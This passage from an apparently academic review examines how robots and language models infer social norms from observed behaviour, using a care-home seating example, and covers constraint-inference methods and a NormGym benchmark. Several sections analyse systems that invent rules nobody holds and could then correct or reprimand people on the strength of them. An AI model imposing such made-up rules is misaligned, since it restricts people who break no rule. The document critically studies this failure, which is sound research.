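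The two questions about objecting separate the cases if someone compares the totals. A resident who would not object but thinks others would may disagree with a rule that everyone else wants. If 15 of 20 residents would object, she is right about them. If only 3 would object but 17 expect others to, most residents are wrong about each other, which is pluralistic ignorance. The totals can also show that most residents object privately but few expect anyone else to. Brennan and his colleagues would not yet count that as a norm.

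Deutchman and colleagues' results point to a weakness in the last question. If people infer approval from frequency, residents may guess that others would object to a move just because nobody ever moves. A habit would then produce the same answers as a norm that residents privately dislike. It would help to ask each resident whether she would change seats if she knew nobody minded. If she would, she stays in her chair because of what she believes about the others, not out of habit.

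It also matters who answers. In *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, Goldring and Heiphetz found that participants expected a person to treat behaviour as moral when it was common in that person's own group, but not when it was common in another group. Staff and residents might therefore infer different rules from behaviour in the same dining room, and pooling their answers would hide the difference.

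Even perfect questionnaire answers would settle only whether a common behaviour is also a norm. They could show that talking over residents with dementia is not obligatory, but not whether it should stop. The residents most affected may also be the least able to fill in a questionnaire.

### Recording doubt and disagreement

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle trained a norm-learning algorithm on survey answers in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. In their first survey, 100 online participants looked at pictures of scenes such as a library and a boardroom, and typed actions that one is "allowed", "not allowed" or "supposed" to perform there. The researchers kept the seven most frequent answers of each type for each scene. In the second survey, 360 participants judged 14 actions per scene, half from that scene's list and half from other scenes. The algorithm learned from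 the answers to one question, "Is this action permitted here?"

With this wording, asking about sitting in one's usual lunch seat would not reveal a rule, because that is permitted whether it is a habit or an obligation. The surveyor would have to ask whether taking another seat is permitted. Asking directly about duties can also mislead. In a similar survey of 100 people by Malle and colleagues, people said yes over 90% of the time when asked whether one is "supposed" to do a scene's own actions there, but they also said yes about half the time to actions the researchers had brought in from other scenes. Some of those actions may really have applied, but a yes in a survey like this is still weak evidence that anyone demands the action.

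The algorithm handles uncertain answers by giving each norm an interval, [α, β], from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining incomplete evidence. Here α is the degree of belief that the evidence commits to the norm, and β is 1 minus the degree that it commits against it. The gap between them is what the evidence leaves open. With no evidence the interval is [0, 1]. When a respondent gives a clear answer, the update amounts to

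α_new = p₁α_old + p₂e  
β_new = p₁β_old + p₂e,

where e is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. If p₂ is 0.1, a first yes changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a no after that changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. Every answer narrows the gap, whether or not it agrees with earlier ones. Many conflicting answers therefore produce a narrow interval near the middle, while a lack of answers leaves a wide one.

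In one run, a simulated agent learned from answers in which everyone thought reading was permitted in the library and 42% thought talking was. Its interval was [0.63, 1.0] for reading and [0.27, 0.64] for talking. For drinking, on which it had no data, the interval stayed at [0, 1]. A single score of 0.5 could have meant either disagreement or ignorance. However, the interval for talking does not show why people disagreed, or whether they were speaking for themselves or for others.

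A narrow interval can also be wrong. For part of the run, a second agent was unsure whether it was in the library or in the boardroom, where everyone thought talking was permitted. It counted some of the same answers towards both places, and its final interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78]. This is narrower than the first agent's interval but misses the true figure of 0.42.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on survey answers, but their data format also accepts observed behaviour. They suggest that a robot could interpret someone's silence in a library as endorsing the norm of being quiet there. Interpreting seating at lunch the same way would bring back the error that the survey was supposed to prevent. With p₂ at 0.1, seeing only 22 residents sit in their usual chairs would move the robot's interval for "residents must keep their seats" from [0, 1] to [0.90, 1].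 Sarathy and colleagues use almost the same interval, [0.9, 1], to illustrate a confident belief that people must be quiet in a library.

The format allows a source's view to be unknown, so a designer could record the view on seating as unknown instead. Olson and Forbus describe a more informative option, assigning belief to the undecided set {Obligatory, Optional}. Each uneventful lunch would then count against the idea that the usual seats are forbidden, without adding to the belief that they are obligatory. Olson and Forbus did not need this option in their tests, where people stated the norms outright.

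## How learning methods turn frequency into obligation

A robot that applies the rules of probability correctly can still become almost certain of a duty that does not exist if the true explanation for the behaviour it observes is not among those it compares.

### Ten lunches in the same chair

Suppose the robot watches one resident, Ada, and considers two explanations for where she sits. Either the other residents demand that she keep her usual seat, in which case she sits there with probability 0.98, or she chooses freely each day between two chairs, in which case she sits there with probability 0.5. Each lunch in the usual seat multiplies the odds in favour of obligation by 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. Ten independent lunches multiply them by

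1.96¹⁰ ≈ 837.

A robot that began with odds of only 1 to 9 that the behaviour was obligatory would now have odds of about 93 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

Most of this confidence arises because the assumption of free choice predicts Ada's behaviour badly. If free choice meant picking one of twenty chairs at random, the same ten lunches would favour obligation by more than eight trillion to one, even though the robot would have no more information about what the residents demand.

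A third explanation is that Ada likes her chair, or has never thought of moving, so she sits there with probability 0.98, although nobody would mind if she sat elsewhere. The starting beliefs in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Chance of the usual seat at each lunch | Belief before | Belief after ten lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Habit | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
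| Free choice | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.001 |

Belief in obligation rises a little, but only because free choice has been ruled out and its share divided between obligation and habit. Every lunch in the usual seat multiplies the weights of both by 0.98, so the ratio between them stays where the designer set it. After a thousand lunches, belief in obligation would still be 0.18.

The earlier figure of 93 to 1 correctly compares how well obligation and free choice explain the lunches. It would be a mistake to read it as the odds that Ada has a duty, because that assumes the lunches can't be a habit.

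A designer might try to break the tie by giving habit a slightly lower figure, such as 0.95. A hundred lunches without an exception would then favour obligation by about 22 to 1. But this result depends entirely on assuming that people keep rules more faithfully than habits, and many drivers break the speed limit even though they never miss their nightly habit of brushing their teeth.

### Norms as rules that nearly everyone follows

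Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave simulated agents a more careful form of this reasoning. They adapted Melting Pot, a simulator from the AI company DeepMind, so that agents gather apples beside a river. The apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". One norm forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another obliges cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty.

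Formally, a norm ν is a function that labels what an agent has done so far as compliant (0) or as a violation (1). An agent's initial belief in the norm is the probability it gives to

(1/HM) Σₜ Σⱼ [1 − ν(hⱼᵗ)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where M is the number of agents, H the number of time steps, hⱼᵗ the history of agent j up to step t, and ε the rate of violations that the definition allows. In other words, a norm is a rule that the agents follow at least 1−ε of the time. Oldenburg and Tan introduce norms as "shared expectations", but the formula leaves out whether anybody minds a violation. With ε at 0.1, keeping one's usual lunch seat would count as a norm in the imagined care home.

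The agents do more than count, though. The learner assumes that the others pursue their own interests within whatever norms exist, and that they know those norms for certain. It then compares what it sees with what a self-interested agent would do:

1. For each candidate norm, it plans on the other agents' behalf, working out how valuable each available action would be to them if that norm were in force.
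2. It converts these values into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its value.
3. When another agent acts, it raises its belief in the norms that made the action more likely and lowers its belief in those that made it less likely.

A simplified calculation with Oldenburg and Tan's settings shows how this works. An apple is worth 1, and breaking a norm against taking it carries a penalty of 1. Suppose an agent next to an apple can take it or leave it, with no later consequences. Without a norm, the agent leaves the apple with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27. With a norm against taking it, both options are worth 0, so the agent leaves it half the time. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.86. The learner gives each norm a starting probability of 0.05 and accepts it at 0.95. Ten refusals in a row raise the probability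 to 0.96.

Inferring norms from behaviour that seems to go against self-interest is a clear improvement on counting how often people do something, because a frequent action is no evidence of a norm if people would want to do it anyway. If an agent eats every apple it passes, for example, the learner has no reason to infer a duty to eat apples.

But the self-interest baseline works only if the learner knows what the others' interests are. In the simulation, the designers supplied them. At lunch, a robot that assumed all the chairs were equally good would find no selfish reason for Ada to choose the same one every day, and might attribute her choice to a norm. If it knew that she loved the view from the window, it would not need a norm to explain where she sat.

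Once the learner accepts a norm, it also incurs a penalty for violating it. Oldenburg and Tan set this penalty high so that the learner would comply with whatever it had learned. In the model, the penalty turns an accepted norm into an obligation, whether the norm is true or false.

### How many false norms the agents learned

In the main learning experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate norms by combining features of the environment, and the experienced agents followed up to five of them. Each condition had 13 runs. Recall is the share of the norms in force that the newcomer learned, and precision is the share of the norms it learned that were in force. The last column is estimated from these averages.

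| Norms in force | Recall | Precision | False norms learned (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

With five norms in force, the newcomer found about four of them but also accepted about nine false ones, which nobody followed as norms. With one norm in force, precision fell to 0.06, but the estimated number of false norms was no higher. The newcomer seems to have accepted about ten false norms regardless of how many real ones there were. A robot in a community with few rules might therefore be wrong about nearly all the rules it learned.

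More observation made this worse. With five norms in force, recall rose from 0.25 a quarter of the way through to 0.83 at the end, while precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32. By the same estimate, the number of false norms grew from one or two to about nine. The newcomer learned most of the real norms in 300 steps, whereas methods without this kind of planning have needed millions, but it also learned the false norms in those 300 steps.

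One cause Oldenburg and Tan found in the runs was what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The other agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river so regularly that it didn't get that dirty, so they never moved while it was. A care robot could make the same mistake if staff always cleared the tables by two o'clock. Nobody would have sat at an uncleared table after two, so the robot might infer that doing so is forbidden.

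The definition of a norm does not exclude such cases, because it averages compliance over all agents and all time steps, including those at which an agent could not have broken the rule. A prohibition on something that never comes up therefore has perfect compliance.

The other main cause was overlap between candidate norms. The list included a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, and separate duties at 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%. A cleaner that follows the 30% rule also follows the other six. Ideally, a learner would infer that the 30% rule accounts for all the cleaning, making the others redundant. But tracking every possible combination of 68 norms would take far too much computation, so Oldenburg and Tan had the newcomer update its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one in force. This meant that evidence for one rule could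 never count against a redundant one.

The precision figures overstate the problem because they count these redundant rules as errors, even though a cleaner who believes all seven would behave exactly like one who believes only the first. Oldenburg and Tan do not say how many of the false norms were of this kind. The ban on moving beside a dirty river is a more serious error, because it would stop an agent just when someone ought to clean the river.

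The newcomer also made the opposite mistake of doubting a real duty. Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples, but after 300 steps the newcomer's belief in it averaged only 0.4. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase cleaners who kept moving, and the newcomer tended to take these failures as evidence that the duty did not exist. A robot in a care home would make the same mistake if staff believed strongly in speaking directly to residents but were usually too rushed to do it.

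These agents could not see anyone react to a violation, unlike the newcomers in the tests by Li and colleagues. In further experiments by Oldenburg and Tan, agents also learned norms from one another, so one agent's false norm could become evidence for the next agent.

### Potential obligations at every step

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, wanted agents to be able to learn norms in a society where everyone complies. Other methods at the time relied on observing a violation and a punishment, which may never occur if people behave well. The method they proposed starts from a library of plans that everyone in the society is assumed to share. Each plan breaks a task such as "travel to Paris" into smaller ones such as "buy a ticket" and "go to the airport".

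The algorithm first identifies the plan a person is carrying out. It lists every subtask the person performs, and every state they pass through, as a potential obligation. Then it generates all the other plans that would have achieved the same goal from the same starting point. It lists anything that appears only in those plans as a potential prohibition, since a prohibition would explain why the person avoided it. As more people pursue the same goal, the algorithm drops any potential obligation that someone didn't meet and any potential prohibition that someone violated.

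This method produces many rules from Ada's lunches. She walks in, crosses to the window, sits in her usual chair and eats, and each of these steps becomes a potential obligation for anyone having lunch. She could have eaten just as well in another free chair, so sitting in any of those becomes potentially prohibited. If Ada is the only person the robot sees at lunch, and she always does the same thing, it will never discard any of these rules.

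In this basic version, a single exception is enough to delete a real norm, so Oren and Meneguzzi added a second version that counts the evidence for and against each possible norm and accepts the norm if the ratio is high enough. The algorithm therefore uses how often a behaviour occurs to judge whether it is obligatory. Prohibitions pass even more easily, because the algorithm lists anything nobody has ever done as a potential prohibition, even if nobody has ever had a reason to do it.

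The published steps for obligations also seem to contain a mistake. They add to the tally in favour of an obligation whenever somebody performs the action, but no step adds to the tally against it. If the steps are followed literally, one occurrence makes an action a potential obligation, and only a conflicting prohibition can remove it. This would fit Oren and Meneguzzi's remark that the number of potential obligations grows with the amount of data.

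Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the algorithm can produce false positives, but argue that one kind is harmless. Suppose agents are really prohibited from entering two squares of a grid, and a third square can be reached only through them. No compliant agent will enter the third square, so the algorithm lists it as prohibited too. They write that such errors "are not a problem in practice", because compliant agents could not reach that square anyway.

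This is right for a robot that uses its rules only to decide where to go itself. If a care home closes both corridors to its sun room because of an infection, a robot that wrongly believes the sun room itself is off limits will behave exactly like one that knows only about the corridors. The two robots will differ if they also correct other people. When a daughter wheels her father into the sun room through the garden door, she breaks no rule, but the mistaken robot may tell her to leave. Once the corridors reopen, that robot will still wrongly count the first resident to go back in as breaking a rule.

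The argument also covers very few of the false prohibitions that the method can produce, because it applies only to states that nobody can reach without breaking a real rule. It doesn't cover a false prohibition on sitting in the chair next to Ada's, for example, because she could move there at any time without breaking any rule.

Oren and Meneguzzi defend false obligations differently, suggesting that they may be informal conventions rather than errors. People may follow these conventions because they have no other choice or because it suits them better. Neither reason makes a behaviour a convention in Lewis's sense. Residents who enter the dining room by its only door have no alternative, and someone who sits where she likes, whatever the others do, has only a preference. Oren and Meneguzzi planned to filter out obligations that people meet only because they have no alternative. That would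 remove an obligation to use the door but not one concerning Ada's chair, since there are other chairs.

They describe only one test, an unpublished run of an earlier version of the algorithm on a simulated road network. The algorithm identified the prohibited and obligatory places and actions when every driver complied, but it produced many false obligations when it had data from only a few journeys. They also noted that actions with different costs would create false positives. A driver who avoids a road because it is slow looks the same as one who avoids it because it is forbidden.

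### Forbidding whatever nobody did

Costs are central to a third family of methods, which come from robotics and were designed mainly for safety. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. Constraint inference usually takes the goal as known and infers what the expert must not do. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had a program search for ways of doing the task at a lower cost than the expert's. They reasoned that if the expert passed up a lower-cost way, it must be unsafe.

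Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation of probabilities. Their program starts with a model of how people would behave if nothing were off limits, in which better paths are more likely but people sometimes choose worse ones. If C is a set of constraints, the probability of a set of N demonstrated paths is

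P(demonstrations | C) = (1/Z(C)ᴺ) × e^R(1) × … × e^R(N),

where R(i) is the reward the expert earned on path i, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that C still allows. The formula gives a probability of zero if C rules out any path that the expert took. The expert's rewards are fixed, so the program can make the demonstrations more likely only by shrinking Z(C), which means ruling out paths that the expert didn't take.

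For example, suppose there are three equally good routes from the kitchen to the lounge, and a carer goes through the hall on all ten of her recorded trips. If all three routes are allowed, the model gives this record a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. If the other two are forbidden, the probability is 1. A rule against the other two therefore makes the record 59,049 times as likely, even if the carer goes through the hall only out of habit. The model cannot account for habit because it assumes that each choice is independent of the last.

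Scobee and Sastry recognised that if the program may choose any set of constraints, the best explanation is always to forbid every action that the expert did not take in each situation. They discussed several ways to prevent this, including limiting the program to a library of plausible constraints and penalising large sets. They chose a method that adds constraints one at a time, starting with whichever rules out the most probable behaviour that nobody showed. The program stops when another constraint would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

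The designer decides what counts as "slightly". In tests on a simulated grid, a stricter stopping rule and more demonstrations each reduced the number of false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very lax rule, the program's predictions fitted the data closely, but many of its constraints were false. A designer who judged the program by this fit would have preferred those settings.

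The program also missed the grid's ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom right-hand corner had little reason to make that move, so its absence was almost no evidence of a ban. This is an advantage over methods that treat everything nobody does as forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the program on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle, along with three constraints that did not exist. For this test, they had first recorded how people crossed the same floor without the obstacle. A care robot would need a similar record of where residents sit when no rule applies, and it is unlikely to have one if it arrives long after everyone has settled in.

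Even a correctly inferred constraint may not be a norm. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" both for a speed limit and for the greatest acceleration a car's engine can manage. The difference may not matter when a car is planning a route, but it matters a great deal when a robot corrects people, because nobody deserves a reprimand for failing to do the impossible, or for doing something the robot had wrongly thought impossible.

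### Learning from several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tried to stop programs from forbidding "all untaken rather than just unsafe behavior". They observed that some constraints hold across tasks. For example, a cook shouldn't break plates whether making toast or washing up. Someone making toast leaves most of the kitchen untouched, but people use more of it over many tasks, and each new task shows that some previously untried actions are allowed.

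The method is a game between two parts of the program. One searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward within the current constraint. The other chooses a new constraint that penalises this behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's. In the multi-task version, a single constraint has to work for all the tasks.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that each had a different start or destination. A program trained on one task inferred walls that weren't there, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate program on each task and combining the results did not work either. One program trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze's actual walls.

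Kim and colleagues proved that a program can identify exactly what is forbidden if the experts it learns from are optimal and it sees as many suitably different expert strategies as there are combinations of situation and action. On Scobee and Sastry's small grid, with 81 squares and eight possible moves, that would be 648 strategies. Kim and colleagues considered these requirements too demanding, so they also proved a weaker result, which is that a program will do well on average on new tasks if it has seen enough tasks of the same kind.

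Data from more tasks would help a care robot in some cases. If Ada sits by the door for bingo and near the piano for concerts, the robot learns that those chairs are not forbidden in general. But if she sits by the window for everything, watching her at bingo only strengthens the mistaken inference that other seats are forbidden. The method also assumes that the constraint is the same in every task. If some seats really were forbidden, but only at lunch, the robot would miss that rule after seeing people use them at bingo. Multi-task data show the robot more of what people do, but the method still can't explain a repeated choice as a habit.

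Some researchers deliberately adopt the extreme solution. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and others that treats all unfamiliar behaviour as unsafe and limits the robot to mixtures of what experts have done. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot may do badly at any new task. That limitation could still be acceptable for a machine that might injure somebody. The case for caution is much weaker when the robot applies the same constraint to people, who would then have to stick to what they had done before.

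### What has followed since 2025

Kim and colleagues' game remains in use. *ILCL* (2025) extends it to constraints on the order and timing of events, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses it to help keep machines within a safe region. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such methods recover all the states from which failure is unavoidable, which is a wider set than the failures themselves. This is useful for keeping a drone away from a wall, but a robot that learned social rules this way could forbid more than anyone demands.

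The method closest to the lunch-seat problem separates what everyone must avoid from what individuals like. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two kinds of traveller on a six-by-six grid. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could cross water. The program received 20 unlabelled journeys and grouped them by preference. It then searched for constraints that would make both groups' journeys more likely, and identified water as a constraint.

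It also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had visited them. Only unvisited squares could become constraints, so a square that even one person had used could not be wrongly forbidden. In the dining room, such a program could attribute Ada's choice of seat to her love of the window and Ben's to his wish to be near the door. But it could still forbid a draughty chair that everybody avoids.

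Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid forbidding everything people leave undone. Their program generates only variations that are close to what the expert did and would have earned more reward, and treats these as examples of what is forbidden. They report that, in simulated robot control tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also learned from fixed data, and needed no recordings of unsafe behaviour.

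The program also uses a standard result about the best choice under a constraint. Leaving out the physics of movement, it can be written

∇r = λ∇c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

Here r is the reward, c is a function that is negative where behaviour is allowed and zero at the limit, ∇ gives the direction and steepness of a function's slope, and λ measures how strongly the constraint limits the expert. If the expert could gain more reward by going a little further in some direction, the left-hand side is not zero. Then λ is not zero either, so c must be zero, which means the expert is at the limit of what is allowed.

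Suppose the robot assumes that residents like to be as warm as possible, and Ada always stops two metres from the fire. The robot would infer a rule against going closer. There may be such a rule, but Ada may just find it too hot any closer. Any mistake in the robot's assumptions about what she wants appears in its results as a constraint on her. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that these methods generally assume the program can observe the rewards, because otherwise many combinations of rewards and constraints would explain the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also assume in their main method that the reward is known.

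More recordings of the same kind may not help, because residents eating lunch are not trying to teach a robot about seating. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that demonstrations can be uninformative if people produced them without intending to teach the constraint, and proposes deliberately generating informative ones.

A designer could include habit in the reward by assuming that people enjoy what is familiar. With any of these methods that weigh rewards, the robot could then explain Ada's lunches without a rule. But if it had to estimate from the same records how much people enjoy the familiar, it could explain the carers' knocking the same way, and might conclude that they were free to stop knocking.

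## What evidence separates a habit from an obligation

A robot can learn more about whether a common behaviour is obligatory from a few departures than from years of conformity, because departures give other people a reason to object if they mind.

### Five departures without a complaint

Suppose the residents do demand fixed seats, and speak up rather more readily than in the earlier example, so that a departure passes without objection with probability 0.4. If the seating is a habit, there is still an occasional objection, perhaps because Ada has taken a chair with somebody's cardigan on it, and the probability of no objection is 0.98. Both figures are invented. Each unchallenged departure multiplies the odds of obligation against habit by 0.4/0.98, and five independent ones multiply them by

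(0.4/0.98)⁵ ≈ 1/88.

A thousand lunches in the usual seat left the robot's belief in an obligation at 0.18. Five unchallenged departures would lower it to about 0.0025. A departure is 30 times as likely to draw an objection if there is an obligation as if there isn't (0.6 against 0.02), so it would take about four unchallenged departures to cancel the effect of one objection.

The calculation starts from a departure that has already happened, so the designer has to guess how often people object to one, not whether they keep rules more faithfully than habits. The robot might be able to check that guess by recording how often staff speak up when a colleague breaks one of the home's written rules, such as washing hands before serving food.

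The factor of 88 also assumes that each departure gave somebody a fresh chance to object. If Ada sits by the door all week while the one resident who would mind is in hospital, the robot knows little more on Friday than it did on Monday. A group that demands an action also excuses some people from it. Nobody scolds a visitor or a resident on her first day for taking the wrong chair, whether or not there is a rule. To use departures as evidence, a robot would need more than a log of who sat where. It would have to record who departed, whether they had an excuse and who was there to see it.

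### A benchmark with visible sanctions

Li and colleagues use the term "normative competence" for the ability to learn from such reactions. They take it from work by their co-author Gillian Hadfield and others, which describes an agent that can detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust both its own conduct and its sanctioning of others. Attribution is often the hard part, because a frown across the dining room doesn't show which behaviour caused it.

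NormGym tests most of this in a simple grid world. A newcomer joins a community of scripted agents in a setting such as a café, where it has to take a seat and then leave. The community follows one of 50 hidden norms, which fall into four families: where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and how they share seats, doors and space. Agents might have to leave by the left-hand door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag or fill the seats from left to right. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that a language model could not just recall them from training.

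The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and, after each one, reports its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The red X beside a violator lasts for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each of its own violations, so one violation cancels the points from both goals. Its final guess then stays fixed for three new episodes in the café and three in a different setting, such as a library. The shortest route from each starting position breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm cannot comply by luck. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation.

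| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new setting | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human score per norm (25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm in words, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The models scored only slightly lower in a new setting, which suggests that what they did learn was more general than a route through one café.

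The human score counts only the best attempt at each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so each norm received about four attempts. If every attempt had a 40% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 87% of the time. The score was meant to check that people could solve the tasks, which they could, but it isn't evidence that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

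Four smaller open models scored at most 4.0% in either setting. Programs that learned by trial and error, with a million steps of practice on each norm, scored 8.0% and 12.7% in the café. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, these programs completed nearly every task there. With the penalties in place, they spent over half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they only waited. They seem to have learned that moving was risky, but not which moves would be penalised.

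### A habit ignored and a rule imagined

Two of the further tests apply directly to the lunch-seat example. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every episode and gave all the background agents an extra habit that carried no sanctions. The habit was leaving by the same door when the hidden norm concerned how or when to move, and pausing after every step when it concerned access or sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm.

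The model did worse on the two norms that forbade using a particular door. For one of them, it attributed the pauses to agents queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door. So the habit affected what the model inferred, even though the model did not mistake it for the norm.

Oren and Meneguzzi's method would have done worse, because it lists anything everybody does as a potential obligation. But the conditions were favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already mastered these eight norms, each red X directed it towards the real one, and the instructions told it that the group was following a norm. In the dining room there may be no rule about seats, and NormGym doesn't include a community with habits but no norm.

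In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that a rule forbade agents to move when they were within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none of these moves received a red X. The model kept to its conclusion until one of its own moves received a sanction at step 96.

NormGym punishes every violation, so one unpunished counterexample refutes a rule. In the dining room, where objections are assumed to be less reliable, 173 independent unpunished counterexamples would still cut the odds of the rule by a factor of more than 10⁶⁷.

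The set-up may explain some of this. The model's memory covered the last ten steps in detail, but it recorded sanctions only against the model, so the model had no running count of what other agents had done without being sanctioned. However, there were about three counterexamples per step on average, and the current image would have shown that none of them had received a red X, so a careful observer would not have needed a long memory to notice this.

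The two tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol can disregard a habit when sanctions point to something else, but makes poor use of the absence of sanctions. In the test with the extra habit, it could succeed by working out what the red Xs had in common, without reasoning that the habit was optional because departures from it went unpunished. Ruling out the imaginary rule about other groups required that reasoning, which the model failed to do.

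Li and colleagues found the same tendency across their tests, which is stronger evidence than a single run. The models' stated norms improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on others' behaviour and their own mistakes. The models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the right answer, even though they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

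False prohibitions are especially hard to correct in a robot that learns mainly from its own violations. If it treats the chair by the door as off-limits to everyone, it will never put a tray there, so nobody will get a chance to show that they don't mind.

The models stated many rules that no one in the community held. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol break each final answer into separate rules and compare them with the true norm. Claude Opus 5 had the best compliance scores, but 43% of its rules were spurious and another 29% repeated the general instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added that agents must leave by a certain route and keep out of certain areas. Extra rules need not lower compliance scores, as long as the newcomer can still reach its goals while obeying them. NormGym's newcomers can only move or wait, so the benchmark does not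 measure what would happen if Claude Opus 5 started correcting people who left by another route.

### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise: picking the hidden norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a combination of choosing actions and judging others.

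| Training | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choosing a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 0.0% |
| Choosing and judging | 13.7% |

The best result was seven successes in 51 café episodes, three for each of the 17 norms. In the exercises, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 79.9%, but its joint success did not change when it had to find a norm for itself. After every kind of training, the model barely revised its stated norm when it saw how other agents behaved or what happened to them. Larger models might benefit more, but for this one, recognising violations in an exercise and learning from them in a community appear to be different skills.

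### Objections in words

You can often tell from a spoken objection what somebody did wrong, while a red X shows only that they did something wrong. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a system that learned from such objections on a Baxter, a two-armed robot. In their demonstration, a person stops the robot as it is about to throw an object away. When somebody else later asks it to discard the same object, the robot refuses.

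Tan and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that picks up a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker conveys that the mug is Casey's, that the robot should leave it alone, and that the reason is that it belongs to someone. The robot can therefore learn a general rule from a single objection, instead of working it out from many examples of forbidden and permitted objects. The objection also helps the robot choose among the many rules that fit the same examples, because it rules out explanations such as the mug's colour or its place on the desk.

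Permissions also count as evidence. If the robot has a rule against touching Blake's things and Blake says it can move a pen, the program searches for a narrower rule that allows this. The program treats anything nobody has forbidden as allowed, so residents in the dining room would be free to sit anywhere until somebody objected.

The robot can also reason backwards from an objection to a fact about who owns what. It uses Bayes' rule:

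P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody owns a mug, and the only rule it knows is that it must not throw away things people own. If someone tells it not to throw the mug away, it becomes certain that the mug has an owner. If there was also an even chance that some other rule protected the mug, its estimate that somebody owns it would rise only to 46%. In both cases, the robot assumes that the objection follows from a rule. It cannot represent a speaker who just wants the mug left there for a minute. The same kind of gap led a robot with no concept of habit to infer a duty from ten lunches.

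In a simulation in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a robot learned from both instruction and feedback as it crossed a grid world. It learned faster when teachers commented on which rooms were acceptable rather than on individual movements. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a robot needs common-sense inference as well as data to grasp what a norm is for. An objection that gives a reason, such as "Don't, she's asleep", would state some of that purpose directly.

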